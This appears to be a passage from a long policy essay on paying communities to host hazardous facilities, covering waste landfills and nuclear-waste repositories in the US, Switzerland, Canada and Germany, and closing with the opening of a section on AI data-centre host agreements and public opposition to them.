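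### Did the facilities or the people come first?

The waste industry's main reply to the 1987 study was that it used population data from the wrong time. The data came from the 1980 census, although many sites had opened in the early 1970s or before. McDermott (1994), in *Balancing the Scales of Environmental Justice*, argues that the study therefore shows who lived near the sites years later, and little about who lived there when companies chose them. A landfill may itself make an area poor if it lowers house prices, because people with money may leave and poorer people may move in for the cheap housing.

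McDermott, who was director of government affairs at WMX Technologies, a large waste company, also reports the company's own count. Of about 130 WMX disposal sites, 76% were in postal areas where the white share of the population was at least the state average. This proves very little, because most of a state's postal areas can be whiter than the state average. If a state had ten postal areas of equal population, nine of them 90% white and one 10% white, the state average would be 82%, and nine of the ten areas would be above it. A company that chose sites at random would, on average, put 90% of them in those nine areas, so a figure of 76% would mean it had put a disproportionate share in the minority area.

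Been's 1994 article, *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods*, tested the industry's explanation by re-examining the places covered by two of the best-known studies. The southeastern communities with hazardous waste landfills were already disproportionately Black when the landfills arrived, and they did not change much afterwards. In Houston, waste facilities went somewhat disproportionately to poor and Black neighbourhoods, which then became poorer and more Black. Biased siting and the housing market could therefore both contribute, to degrees that vary by place.

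Later research did not settle the matter quickly. In 1995 the General Accounting Office reviewed ten studies and found that their answers varied with the type of facility, how large an area counted as its neighbourhood and the statistical method. Heiman thinks that people living with contamination should not have to wait for this debate to end. That is reasonable as an argument for cleanup.

For host agreements, though, it matters a great deal whether the poverty or the facility came first. If companies choose places that are already poor, the question is whether residents can bargain on fair terms. If poorer people move in after the facility is built, a lump sum paid at the start goes to earlier residents who then sell and leave, while the newcomers live with the smell. A yearly payment or a continuing service would reach the newcomers.

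### What would fair siting mean?

Better data would not settle what counts as fair. According to Been, advocates had been wise to make only general appeals to equality, because agreeing on a definition might have split their coalition. But Been also challenged them to be more exact, since every leading theory of fairness faces serious objections once translated into siting rules.

*Hazardous Waste Facility Siting* lists several principles that a policy could follow, including seeking the greatest total benefit, placing burdens on those best able to bear them, and sparing places that have borne risks in the past. These principles can conflict with each other and with local wishes. In 1993 a member of Congress proposed requiring officials to reject waste facilities in any "environmentally disadvantaged" community, meaning one that already had certain facilities and was disproportionately poor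 or minority. Such a rule protects a town from a developer who ignores its residents, but it could also stop the town from signing a deal that most of them want.

The case against payment consists of four arguments, and a reply to one of them often leaves the others standing.

### Poor towns ask for less

Robert Bullard, the sociologist whose research on Houston helped found the field, objects that payment asks poor people to accept risks that others can afford to escape. Suppose a plant would do the same harm in two towns. Households in the richer town want $20,000 each to accept it, while households in the poorer town, who are behind on the rent, will settle for $6,000. A developer that needs consent will go to the poorer town. Its residents may prefer having the plant and $6,000 to having neither, but if every developer does the same, most hazardous plants end up beside poor people.

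Sachs (1996) suggests in *The Mescalero Apache Indians and Monitored Retrievable Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* that well-off voters may like voluntary schemes because they can expect never to host a facility and can tell themselves that the poor community chose freely.

Defenders reply that poor communities were getting these facilities without payment, as happened in Warren County, and that taking the money away would leave them with only the hazard. Sachs points out that the likely alternative to voluntary siting is a government imposing a site, which has a worse record on fairness. Environmental-justice campaigners have also sought payment when a plant was already there. Residents of the Diamond neighborhood in Norco, for example, spent years trying to make Shell buy their homes.

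This reply is strong when the facility would come anyway, but weak when the town has a veto, because payment may then be the only reason the town ends up with the facility. Sachs accepts that voluntary schemes will tend to send hazards to poor places, but argues that the real complaint is about inequality itself. Sachs thinks letting poor communities pursue a deal they want is usually better than forcing rich towns to take their share or paying them far more than a poor town would accept.

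One compromise is to stop the price from falling with the town's income. If the law required $20,000 per household wherever the plant went, the developer would save nothing by seeking out people who badly needed money. Poor towns might still volunteer more often, but each household would get $14,000 more than in the example above. Some states' minimum landfill fees work similarly. At the largest American landfills, payments did not clearly depend on the hosts' race or income, though companies may still have chosen poorer places more often.

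### Agreement without good alternatives

Second, critics question whether the town's consent means anything. If a community agrees to a waste plant because it has no clinic, a failing school and few jobs, its agreement reflects those needs and may reveal little about what it thinks of the plant. Eurajoki's dependence on its nuclear employer raised a milder version of this doubt.

The strongest reply comes from people the argument is meant to protect. Two Native American lawyers, Kevin Gover and Jana Walker, described environmentalists who appoint themselves guardians of the tribes as "unspeakably arrogant". They objected to the assumption that a tribe that accepts a waste project must have misunderstood it or been tricked. Sachs adds that people would rightly criticise the federal government if it blocked an ordinary business worth millions of dollars a year to a poor reservation.

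Gowda and Easterling (1998) suggest in *Nuclear Waste and Native America* that poverty could improve people's judgement rather than cloud it. A community that needs the money has a reason to study the risk closely, whereas outsiders who dismiss the project immediately may know much less about it.

Sachs does allow two exceptions, for communities with so few economic options that they have no real choice and for communities that lack the information to judge the deal. Both can be checked, which makes them better tests than whether a community is poor. But the first misses communities that have other options and still lack things they should have had without a deal.

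That gap matters most when a government makes the offer. In the search for a place to store spent nuclear fuel, the benefits the federal government could offer a host included educational assistance, better infrastructure and help with cleaning up existing environmental problems. The government also had a legal duty of trust towards the tribes it was inviting to apply. A private company does not owe a community a school, but a government that offers one may be asking people to accept a hazardous facility in return for something it should already have provided.

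### Health as something to sell

Some critics think payment is wrong even if the price is high and the seller is well informed, because health and safety should not be for sale. Society already forbids some trades between willing people. Sachs cites child labour and selling oneself into slavery, and notes that most people even dislike it when someone buys a place in a queue. The residents of Wolfenschiessen who said they could not be bribed seem to have felt something similar.

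Some Native Americans object on religious grounds. Wallace Black Elk, a Lakota elder, taught that the force binding the atom together is sacred and that splitting it invites retribution, an objection that no payment can resolve. Others object to a particular use of the land rather than to payment itself. Members of the Sac and Fox Nation in Oklahoma who opposed nuclear waste told Gowda and Easterling that they would welcome a detention centre for young offenders, which would also bring jobs and some stigma, because it would help troubled children from the tribe.

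People accept danger for money when they take better-paid work on an oil rig, so a general ban on such trades would be strange. But a repository is unlike a rig job, which a worker can leave. *Hazardous Waste Facility Siting* warns that some of the harm from a hazardous waste site may be irreversible. It argues that larger benefits probably cannot restore the balance when people greatly fear a hazard and only a few places have to take it.

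Defenders have a good answer if they separate the safety standard from the payment. Suppose a proper liner for a landfill costs $2 million more than a thin one, and the company offers the town $1 million to accept the thin one. The company would save $1 million, and the town might be tempted. But the people who would drink the polluted water include children and perhaps residents of the next town, who had no part in the deal. If the regulator requires the proper liner before anyone discusses money, the payment covers only the remaining burdens, such as traffic, smells and lower house prices. Kunreuther and Easterling also recommended this order for winning consent.

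### Less pressure to produce less waste

The fourth argument applies no matter who lives near the site. Heiman reports that by the mid-1990s activists were moving from "not in my backyard" towards "not in anybody's backyard". They wanted companies to produce less toxic waste, and saw offers of compensation as an attempt to divide communities that might otherwise resist together.

The economics behind this is sound. Suppose a factory can avoid making a ton of waste for $80. If local resistance has made landfill space scarce and disposal costs $100 a ton, the factory will cut its waste. If host agreements allow new landfills to open and the price falls to $60, including payments to the towns, the factory will keep producing the waste.

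Some evidence from the United States supports this. Companies made about a hundred applications for commercial hazardous waste landfills and incinerators in the 1980s, but only a few got past local opposition. Disposal prices rose sharply, and most large industrial producers promised to cut their toxic releases by 50% to 90%. Heiman admits that the producers had only promised these cuts, and tighter regulation also helped raise prices.

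However, blocking new sites does nothing about waste that already exists. McDermott describes a project to move lead-contaminated soil from a mostly Black housing development in West Dallas to a WMX landfill in a mostly white part of Louisiana. Residents there objected to taking waste from another state. If they had won, the lead might have stayed where children in Dallas played. WMX was earning money from the contract, but the example is fair. Commercial facilities also handled only 4% of American hazardous waste at the time, and the companies that produced the rest dealt with it on their own premises. Fewer commercial sites could therefore mean more waste kept at factories, which also have people living nearby.

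Payment can also reduce waste, as critics want. If a landfill would open with or without an agreement, a fee of $10 a ton makes disposal more expensive and gives factories slightly more reason to cut their waste. But agreements can increase waste when they make new sites possible, which is usually why developers want them.

### The search for a tribal host

All four arguments came up in the 1990s, when the US government and then a group of power companies tried to pay a Native American tribe to store spent nuclear fuel. The facility would have kept the fuel above ground for decades, until a permanent repository was ready.

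In 1987 Congress created the post of Nuclear Waste Negotiator to find a volunteer to host spent nuclear fuel. The law offered a host $5 million a year before the fuel arrived and $10 million a year afterwards, and the Negotiator could agree to more. David Leroy, who took the post in 1990, also offered communities grants to investigate hosting: $100,000 for a first look, $200,000 for closer study and $2.8 million for a final stage that included talks with the government. A community could withdraw at any time before its proposal went to Congress.

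On paper, this met most of the conditions defenders of payment ask for. But a county could take part only if its governor agreed, and no governor came forward. In Grant County, North Dakota, voters removed all three county commissioners after learning that they had accepted a grant. Counties in Wyoming and Utah wanted to go further, but their governors stopped them.

That left the tribes, which did not need a governor's permission because they are sovereign. Gowda and Easterling count 24 tribes that applied for grants, fewer than 5% of those eligible, and most soon dropped out. At a special meeting, Sac and Fox members forced their leaders to withdraw, and the tribe returned its $100,000 grant.

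Sachs accuses the government of targeting tribes, and calls this especially reprehensible because the tribes had already suffered from uranium mining and nuclear weapons work. Leroy had written to every tribal council in the country, and in a 1991 speech to tribal leaders he argued that Native American culture was best suited to weighing the burdens of materials that last for thousands of years. Gowda and Easterling are more cautious and consider the governors' veto fair in itself, but if officials could predict that every governor would use it, an invitation open to everyone was in practice an invitation to tribes.

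The governors had overruled officials in poor counties who were interested in the money, and some critics wanted someone to do roughly the same for the tribes. Critics of the tribal offers thought the tribes lacked this protection, but tribal leaders believed they had a right to decide for themselves.

### The Mescalero Apache vote twice

The Mescalero Apache of New Mexico went furthest in the programme. About 3,000 people lived on their reservation, where unemployment was around 30% and almost half the tribe was below the poverty line. But the tribe also owned a luxury hotel with a casino, a ski resort and a sawmill, so Sachs rejects the claim that poverty left it no choice. Grace Thorpe, the Sac and Fox activist who led her own tribe's withdrawal and opposed the whole programme, also rejected that claim.

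In 1993 Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico persuaded Congress to stop the study grants. The tribal council then approached the power companies directly, and 33 of them discussed a private storage site that would hold 20,000 tons of fuel for up to 40 years. The council's leaders estimated that the tribe would gain $250 million over that period, or $6.25 million a year, which is about $2,100 a year for each member.

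Gowda and Easterling give a much higher figure, about $50 million a year for 20 years. That is close to the $57.5 million a year implied by the tribal president's estimate of the project's total revenue, so it may be the store's revenue and not the tribe's share. If the lower figure is right, the private deal was worth less than the government's opening offer of $400 million over 40 years of operation. The promised "high-tech, high-wage jobs" also look doubtful. The leaders themselves estimated employment benefits at $3 million over the life of the project, or $75,000 a year.

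On 31 January 1995 the tribe voted against the project by 490 to 362. Six weeks later it approved the project in a second vote, by 593 to 372. New voters alone cannot explain the change, because turnout rose by 113 while the yes vote rose by 231.

Supporters had organised a petition for a second vote, which the tribal constitution allowed. High Country News reported at the time that tribal leaders went door to door and wrote to residents almost daily. This could be ordinary campaigning. The result resembles the reversal in Wolfenschiessen, where a majority accepted the payment after months of discussion.

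Other details are more worrying. According to Sachs, the tribe's housing director, who controlled 60% of the homes on the reservation, ran the petition drive and had 20 employees collect signatures during working hours. The president, Wendell Chino, had held power for more than 30 years, appointed the election committee and chaired the appeal court. Officials counted the ballots in secret. Members who worked for the tribe and opposed the project lost their jobs. Rufina Laws, who led the opposition, said leaders had promised money to supporters, which the leaders strongly denied.

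Voters also knew little about the contract. Before the first vote, the council held one public meeting, announced the day before, and handed out a two-page summary of its agreement with the power companies. The summary left out that the companies would appoint five of the nine directors, who would decide by majority vote, and that ownership of the fuel could pass to the tribe if the council approved. Under an earlier version of the deal, the companies would have kept ownership of the fuel and therefore liability for accidents.

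Gowda and Easterling judge the process more favorably, stressing that the Mescalero tribe in New Mexico used the federal grants to hire experts and visit similar facilities. Those visits informed the leaders much more than the voters. Nobody has claimed that the first vote was unfair, so it is probably the better guide to what members thought. Half of the tribe was under about 19 years old, and many of those who would have lived beside the storage site for 40 years could not vote.

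New Mexico's legislature, the state's members of Congress and the nearby resort town of Ruidoso opposed the store. Despite the vote, the tribe and the power companies ended their talks in April 1996 after failing to agree on business and legal terms.

### The Skull Valley lease

Some of the companies moved on to the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians in Utah, which had fewer than 150 members. Their consortium, Private Fuel Storage, signed a lease with the chairman, Leon Bear, for a site that would store up to 44,000 tons of nuclear fuel. A lawsuit revealed the payments years later, according to Associated Press' *Tribe, Utility Groups Sue Over Scuttled Utah Nuke Dump*. The band received $200,000 a year while it waited for federal approval, and would have received $1 million a year once the fuel arrived, with a chance to share in the profits.

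| Offer | Yearly payment once fuel arrived | Planned amount of fuel | Payment per ton each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal starting offer | $10 million | Open to negotiation | – |
| Mescalero project, leaders' estimate | $6.25 million on average | 20,000 tons | About $310 |
| Skull Valley lease | $1 million, plus possible profits | Up to 44,000 tons | About $23, plus possible profits |

The Mescalero figure includes expected profits and indirect benefits, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable. But the guaranteed payment at Skull Valley was only a tenth of what Congress had once offered any host. It was still a large sum for such a small band, more than $6,600 a year for each member. If Bullard's objection is right, this is how we would expect the bargaining to go, with the fuel moving towards people for whom a modest payment means a lot.

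The band was divided as well. Margene Bullcreek, who lived on the reservation, led a group that challenged the project before regulators and in court, and accused Bear of running an illegitimate government. Bear later pleaded guilty to federal tax fraud charges. Utah set up an office to oppose the store.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a licence in February 2006, but the Department of the Interior blocked the project that September. The federal government holds reservation land in trust, so the department had to approve the lease. It refused both the lease and a right of way for transporting the fuel because it thought too many questions remained unanswered, according to World Nuclear News' *Rethink on Utah used fuel storage project*. Private Fuel Storage stopped paying the band. The two sued together, and in 2010 a federal court overturned both refusals and sent the applications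 back to the department. The consortium gave up in December 2012, according to *PFS pulls the plug on parking lot dump targeted at Skull Valley* (2012) by Beyond Nuclear, which had campaigned against the store.

The band's lawyer, Tim Vollman, complained that people in Utah called the Goshutes pawns of the nuclear industry and did not believe the band could make decisions about its own land. Bullcreek's supporters could reply that the chairman's signature was not the band's decision. Both complaints could be justified, since outsiders did overrule a tribal government, and that government may not have had its members' agreement.

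### Terms that both sides could accept

Some critics reject any payment for hosting nuclear waste or toxic landfill, and some defenders think the informed consent of any majority is enough. Between these positions, the objections and replies suggest several conditions that would satisfy most people who argue about fairness in good faith.

Both sides could agree that safety standards should come before payment and should be the same in a poor town as in a rich one. A benefit agreement could then give the host community money for the remaining burdens, and power to inspect the site or shut it down.

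A community should also be able to refuse without losing anything it was already entitled to. If a government owes a reservation schools or a clean water supply, it should provide them whether or not the reservation takes the waste. The federal offer failed this test because it included educational help and environmental clean-up among the rewards. It did better in letting communities withdraw and keep their study grants.

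The price should reflect the burden, not the host's poverty. A legal minimum would largely ensure this, and publishing past agreements would help a small community see when an offer is low. For example, nobody outside could compare the terms of the Goshutes' lease with other offers until the parties were already in court. Critics would add that the search for a host has to include places wealthy enough to refuse. Defenders may answer that such places will refuse, in which case either the price has to rise until some of them are tempted or the government has to accept that it has no volunteers.

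Consent needs more than a majority vote on one day. Residents should have the whole contract, advisers the developer did not choose, months to discuss it, and an election that neither the company nor the community's leaders control. Sachs asks whether 51% should be enough for such a decision, and a larger majority would make sense when the hazard will outlast most of the voters. The rules should also set in advance how soon anyone can call a second vote. If residents can reverse a no after six weeks, they should also be able to reverse a yes, at least until construction begins.

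Finally, critics could accept a site more easily if the agreement limited how much waste it would take and required producers to show that they were generating less. The Mescalero leaders planned to take only part of the companies' fuel, so that the government would still need to build a permanent repository. But the agreement they signed in December 1994 doubled the planned capacity to 20,000 tons and left room for 40,000.

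## Who counts as the host when the danger crosses the boundary?

All of these conditions protect the community that receives the offer. Better advisers and a longer debate would have helped voters in Wolfenschiessen, but not people in the next village, who expected to live with much of the same traffic and noise. Every host agreement defines whom the developer consults and pays, usually by municipal boundary, because a council can sign a contract and collect a fee. Lorry traffic, water pollution and falling house prices extend beyond that boundary.

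Three groups can lose out: near neighbours who live inside the host community's boundary but are outvoted, people who live just outside it, and people born long after the host has spent the money.

### Near neighbours who lose the vote

A town usually accepts a facility by a majority of its voters or councillors, most of whom may live some way from the site. In the imaginary town of 2,000 people described earlier, a flat payment of $6,000 each would easily win a vote but leave each of the 200 nearest residents $14,000 worse off.

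The town could avoid this with the same $12 million by paying each near neighbour $21,000 and everyone else about $4,300, which would leave every resident $1,000 ahead. But the other 1,800 residents are the majority, and each would have to give up about $1,700. Unless the law or the developer requires payment by distance, a town vote therefore protects the nearest residents only if the others are generous. An offer to buy nearby houses is a crude way of paying by distance.

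Wolfenschiessen voted in 1995 to accept the repository at Mount Wellenberg, with a turnout of 89.5% and more than 40% of voters opposed. Because the ballot was secret, nobody can tell how many of the opponents lived closest to the mountain. Wolfenschiessen also covers about a third of its canton's area. A household in a far corner of the municipality could vote as a host, while one in neighbouring Dallenwil could not.

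### Wellenberg and the canton's veto

Nagra left Wellenberg off its shortlist in 1981. According to *Technical safety vs. public involvement?*, the government of Nidwalden, Wolfenschiessen's canton, invited the company to explore the mountain in late 1985 without consulting the cantonal parliament or the public. Opposition was strong from the start in Wolfenschiessen itself, in neighbouring Dallenwil and Oberdorf, and in Stans, the cantonal capital. The opponents won the whole canton a legal right to veto the project.

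The canton used it in 1995, when 52% of voters rejected the repository on a turnout of 72.2%. More than 60% voted no in Dallenwil, Oberdorf and Stans. A survey after the vote pointed to worries about safety and health, a feeling that Nagra had been too hasty and brusque, and the fact that Nagra had offered compensation only to Wolfenschiessen.

Nagra and the cantonal government thought 48% support was close enough to try again with a revised proposal. The new design let later operators monitor and retrieve the waste. Nagra asked for permission to dig only an exploratory shaft, not for a licence for the whole repository, and the canton appointed a committee of experts with differing views. The offer of money now covered every municipality in Nidwalden and Engelberg, a tourist resort next to Wolfenschiessen but in another canton. Wolfenschiessen would still have received far more than the rest.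 In 2002 the canton voted no again, with 57.5% against.

| | Offered money in 1995? | In favour, 1995 | Offered money in 2002? | In favour, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfenschiessen | Yes | 55.3% | Yes | 55.6% |
| Dallenwil | No | Under 40% | Yes | 37.1% |
| Nidwalden as a whole | Only Wolfenschiessen | 48% | Yes | 42.5% |
| Engelberg | No | Had no vote | Yes | Had no vote |

Money did not win over Dallenwil. The design and the political mood had also changed, and the smaller sum may have been too small, so this is not a clean test of whether payment works. But a 2007 survey found that Dallenwil's residents stood out for feeling unfairly treated. Nagra had concentrated its information and negotiations on Wolfenschiessen, and the offer to Dallenwil came only after it had helped defeat the project.

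Many people also took the second vote as an affront, because they had fought for the right to decide and had already used it. Changing sides was awkward in a canton of 40,000 people. One opponent told the researchers in 2006 that they were seriously reconsidering but could not do so publicly because friends and business contacts would not understand.

Few voters reported changing sides. In the 2007 survey, 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 remembered voting yes in 2002, and only 3% of those who had voted yes remembered switching to no. Those switches would have raised support to about 50%, but it fell to 42.5%. Either people misremembered their votes or different people turned out the second time. The second explanation fits the researchers' view that the opponents mobilised better.

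Wolfenschiessen also had a grievance, because its voters had backed the repository three times and lost an offer worth more than $3 million a year when the rest of the canton disagreed. Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland* reports that the federal government removed the cantonal veto from the law after the second defeat. This settled the conflict between host and neighbours by taking the decision away from both. Any future vote will be nationwide, and a canton the size of Nidwalden has less than 0.5 per cent of the Swiss population.

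### Stadel and the German border

In September 2022 Nagra chose a new site for all of Switzerland's nuclear waste, under Nördlich Lägern, a region north of Zurich. The surface buildings would stand in the municipality of Stadel, near several villages, some of them in Germany. Construction should start around 2045, after a national vote that Swissinfo expects in the early 2030s.

Local people will be only a small fraction of the electorate in that vote. Werner Ebnöther, a retired computer scientist who opposes the site, told Swissinfo that "here democracy was cancelled", and expects most Swiss voters to be glad the waste is going elsewhere. In the 1980s residents voted 104 to 2 against a test drilling there, in a non-binding ballot. The owners of a farm on the chosen land will probably have to sell it whatever the region thinks.

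Opinion seems to have softened since then. Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* reports that the recent poll that found majority support in the region also found that 52% of people felt the company was dealing satisfactorily with their concerns. About one in six felt that it did not take them seriously. A region can be fairly content with a decision it has no power to refuse, although it is easier to tell a pollster so when the answer won't affect the decision.

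The German villagers have no vote, but they do have representatives in the talks about money. According to Swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation*, the talks have involved the state of Baden-Württemberg, the district of Waldshut and three Swiss cantons. Swissnuclear, which negotiates for the companies that must dispose of the waste, moved from preparation to negotiation at the end of 2025. German participants also helped write the guidelines for the talks, which were published in 2017 and are not binding.

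Swissnuclear intends to pay the municipalities that will have the buildings, and others inside an "impact perimeter", which it defines as the area with a functional connection to the repository. That definition could include or exclude a German village. The talks cover two kinds of payment. One compensates for demonstrable harm and could reasonably go to any place that suffers the noise and traffic. The other rewards the region for its contribution to "a task for society as a whole". A German village might struggle to claim that reward, because that society is Swiss.

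Neither payment is a legal right, even for Stadel, and Swissnuclear will not discuss amounts while the talks continue. The German authorities can therefore take part in the talks, but they cannot stop the project and have no assurance of money.

Jobs may cross the border more easily. Swissinfo reports that hardly anyone in Switzerland expects the workers to come from the region, because the border is near and Swiss wages are attractive. But 79% of people in Nagra's poll expected the repository to bring new jobs.

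### Two hosts and a rejected third in Canada

Who counts as the host has mattered even more in Canada, because the host community has a veto. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit funded by the nuclear industry, promised not to build a repository anywhere without the host community's informed consent. It began looking for sites in 2010 and by the end of 2019 had narrowed the candidates to South Bruce, in southern Ontario, and a site near Revell Lake in the north-west of the province, between the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation.

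Ignace signed a host agreement in March 2024. In a November referendum, 87.4% of participating Wabigoon Lake members were willing to proceed to the regulatory stage, according to NWMO figures in a public submission, *Comments on community hosting willingness as measured by a vote* (Franta, 2026). The NWMO chose Revell Lake on 28 November 2024.

Both hosts have since received money. Ignace announced a C$10 million lump sum in May 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026). Wabigoon Lake's agreement is not public, but its members received payouts in March 2025 from a "milestone payment" to their government.

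Eagle Lake First Nation, which has about 675 members, says the site is in its territory too. It had asked the NWMO for years to treat it as a host, and three weeks after the NWMO's choice, it asked the Federal Court to overturn the decision. Part of its argument, according to Eagle Lake First Nation's *Notice of Application* (2024), is that Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake were one people when they signed a treaty with the Crown in 1873. They became politically separate around 1932 and never divided their harvesting grounds cleanly. On this account, the NWMO gave one part of a people a veto over shared land and refused it to the other. Wabigoon Lake is now a respondent in the case, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al*.

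Eagle Lake also argues from distance, saying that its reserve, about 79 km from the site, is only marginally farther away than either host. That seems to understate the difference. The site lies between Dryden and Ignace, which are roughly 100 km apart, and is roughly 55 km from Dryden, so Ignace is probably about 45 km away. Eagle Lake's territory is the better argument, since people hunt and fish well beyond the edge of a reserve.

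The most serious allegation is that the NWMO rejected Eagle Lake because some of its members had voiced concerns. If so, the NWMO chose as hosts the communities most likely to agree, and their consent proves much less than it seems to. The NWMO met with Eagle Lake at least ten times between 2017 and 2024, and for several years it funded the nation to study the project. But Eagle Lake claims that it never received criteria for host status or reasons for the refusal.

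The NWMO said it chose the site after "extensive technical study and community engagement" and still wants to work with Eagle Lake, according to The Narwhal. By mid-January 2026 the court had not set a hearing date.

Franta's submission contrasts Wabigoon Lake's referendum with the lawsuit Eagle Lake filed without a community vote. The point is fair, although Eagle Lake answers that host status would have led to a referendum. A harder objection is that if Eagle Lake also had a veto, Wabigoon Lake could end up like Wolfenschiessen, overruled by a neighbour despite a clear majority in favour.

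The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, called for consent from every affected nation, including those along the transport routes and in the same watershed. Warren Bernauer and Elysia Petrone endorse this in Policy Options (2025), arguing that the NWMO had committed to seeking consent from "impacted" Indigenous peoples, which plainly covers more people than the two hosts.

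### Bargaining without a veto

Dryden, by contrast, does not oppose the repository. It provides services to the surrounding region and expects the project's workforce to strain its infrastructure. According to the reporter Matt Prokopchuk, the NWMO calls Dryden a "significant neighbouring community" and agreed to pay up to $462,208 towards the city's costs of negotiating an agreement. In a May 2026 submission to the federal agency assessing the project, Dryden insisted that it was "not simply a nearby municipality" (City of Dryden, 2026).

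By October Dryden still had no agreement, and its council asked the federal government not to fast-track the repository. The government had begun considering a fast track in June, according to a Government of Canada page, and had not decided by late October. A town without a veto gets much of its bargaining power from the developer's wish to avoid delay, as landfill towns in Wisconsin did, so a faster approval would leave Dryden with less to bargain with.

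Delay also hurts Eagle Lake. The federal impact assessment began in January 2026 while the lawsuit was still open. Eagle Lake joined the assessment "under duress", as it wrote in its letter *Eagle Lake First Nation Comments* (Morriseau, 2026), because staying out would have left its lands unprotected. According to The Narwhal, its lawyer, Kate Kempton, argues that the more money people have spent on a project, the harder it is for a judge to stop it.

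A right to consultation helps less than a veto, even when a court enforces it. Kebaowek First Nation persuaded a federal judge that the nuclear regulator had not consulted it adequately about a store for low-level waste near Chalk River, in eastern Ontario, and the judge ordered more talks. Kebaowek suspended the talks in September 2026 over funding, and on 16 October the Federal Court of Appeal overturned the judge's ruling and upheld the site's approval. Kebaowek had relied on Canada's law implementing the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which calls for free, prior and informed consent. The appeal court held that the declaration does not automatically override existing Canadian law (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*).

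Eagle Lake cites the same law, so the ruling weakens part of its case. The ruling has less effect on Eagle Lake's other arguments, which rest on the government's constitutional duty to consult and on the NWMO's own promise to hosts.

### People who are not yet born

Spent fuel stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years, but the problem with paying today's residents starts much sooner. Canada's repository will not open until the 2040s at the earliest, yet Ignace has already received its C$10 million. A resident who moves away in 2035 will have shared the benefit without living beside any waste, and a child born there in 2045 will live beside it without having had a say.

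In *Lessons from national approaches*, Flüeler (2024), a Swiss specialist in nuclear waste policy, treats unfairness between generations as a separate problem from unfairness between a host region and the rest of the country. People alive now get the electricity, and later generations may get only the risk. They cannot vote on the facility, and payments to their ancestors do not reach them. In the Nevada surveys, people who worried about future generations were largely unmoved by an offer of money for themselves.

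A trust fund could be a remedy, but only for as long as an institution manages it. If Ignace invested its C$10 million and earned 2% a year after inflation, it could spend C$200,000 a year for as long as the fund lasted. Some of the Australian trusts for mining payments were not operating years after companies and Aboriginal groups had agreed to create them, and no institution has managed money for even a tenth of the time that the waste stays dangerous.

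Compound interest also makes distant harm look trivial. Suppose a leak would do $1 billion of damage in 1,000 years. To cover it, a fund would need about $48,000 today at 1% interest, but only about a hundredth of a cent at 3%. These amounts differ by a factor of several hundred million, and neither is a sensible measure of what people a thousand years from now are owed.

Payments tend to be tied to a facility's licence rather than to the hazard. The villages around Gorleben, in northern Germany, receive about €1.44 million a year for hosting an interim store for nuclear waste, according to *Geld für Zwischenlagerstandorte* (2026), a press release by the local anti-nuclear group Bürgerinitiative Umweltschutz Lüchow-Dannenberg. The payments run until 2034, when the store's licence expires. Germany's search for a permanent repository is running late, so the waste may well stay longer.

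Unlike money, a repository that keeps waste retrievable can leave later generations a choice. Germany requires that the waste be recoverable for 500 years, and Switzerland plans to keep it retrievable while a pilot facility stays open. But 500 years is only 0.5 per cent of 100,000 years. A repository that people can reopen also needs people to guard it, so Flüeler ranks lasting protection above control.

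Dieter Schaltegger, the mayor of Stadel, argues that a national no vote would only pass responsibility for the waste to later generations. He is right, and that is a reason to build a repository somewhere, but it does not settle how safe the repository must be. People who cannot negotiate depend entirely on the safety standard, which is a good reason to keep it out of the bargaining.

### What a wider line costs

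The obvious answer is to include more people, but their number grows quickly with distance from the site. Suppose the population is evenly spread and 6,000 people live within 10 km. Then 24,000 live within 20 km, because doubling the distance quadruples the area. Suppose also that there is one local government for every 6,000 people, and that each is 90% likely to agree, whatever the others do.

| Distance from the site | People inside | Yearly cost at $500 each | Local governments | Chance that all agree |
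|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 6,000 | $3 million | 1 | 90% |
| 20 km | 24,000 | $12 million | 4 | 66% |
| 40 km | 96,000 | $48 million | 16 | 19% |

If the developer paid less to people farther away, with $500 within 10 km, $250 from 10 to 20 km and $125 from 20 to 40 km, the bill would be $16.5 million instead of $48 million. That is still more than five times the cost of paying only the nearest people, and over half of it would go to those at least risk. The last column exaggerates a little, since neighbouring councils influence each other and distant ones may not care. Even so, a rule that everyone affected must consent would stop most projects, and for a risk to the whole world it would mean asking every government.

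Germany's latest budget shows how paying one community leads to paying others. Towns with interim stores had seen larger sums go to Gorleben and to Ahaus, another storage site. In November 2026 the German parliament created a €4 million fund that will pay 16 such towns €250,000 a year each. Paying all 16 the €1.44 million that the Gorleben area receives would cost about €23 million.

Sweden extended benefits beyond the host more cheaply by promising three quarters of them to the candidate municipality that was not chosen, but this covered only two municipalities. In Canada, South Bruce negotiated its own hosting agreement and published it about 180 days before its referendum, according to Sarnia News Today's *South Bruce signs hosting agreement with NWMO* (2024). That gave voters far more time to consider the terms than the Mescalero had, but it did not help anyone outside South Bruce.

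There are two ways to give more people a say. One is to merge everyone into a single electorate, as Switzerland has done, which leaves only one veto but lets distant voters outvote the neighbours. The other is to give each community its own veto, which protects the neighbours but creates more ways for a project to fail.

A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by deciding separately who gets money, consultation and a veto. Dryden needs money for roads and services more than it needs a veto. Eagle Lake is asking for a say over land it uses, and money would not replace that. The developer could pay for measurable burdens regardless of borders, and limit the veto to the few communities whose land or homes the project would take or seriously affect.

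Somebody still has to decide which communities count as hosts. In the 2007 survey in Nidwalden, supporters and opponents of the repository largely agreed that a fair process needs steps people can follow, alternative sites, early information, a chance to take part, and money for independent expertise. A published test for host status would belong on the same list. If the developer has to publish the test before it has a site in mind, it cannot choose hosts by how they are likely to vote.

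## What do AI data-centre agreements pay for?

Data centre developers in the United States now face the kind of resistance that stopped hazardous waste plants in the 1980s. Some have negotiated terms with cities and counties, which is how host agreements reached the AI industry.

### Seven in ten against

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant nearby. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned resource use, mainly water and energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Far fewer mentioned worries about AI itself.

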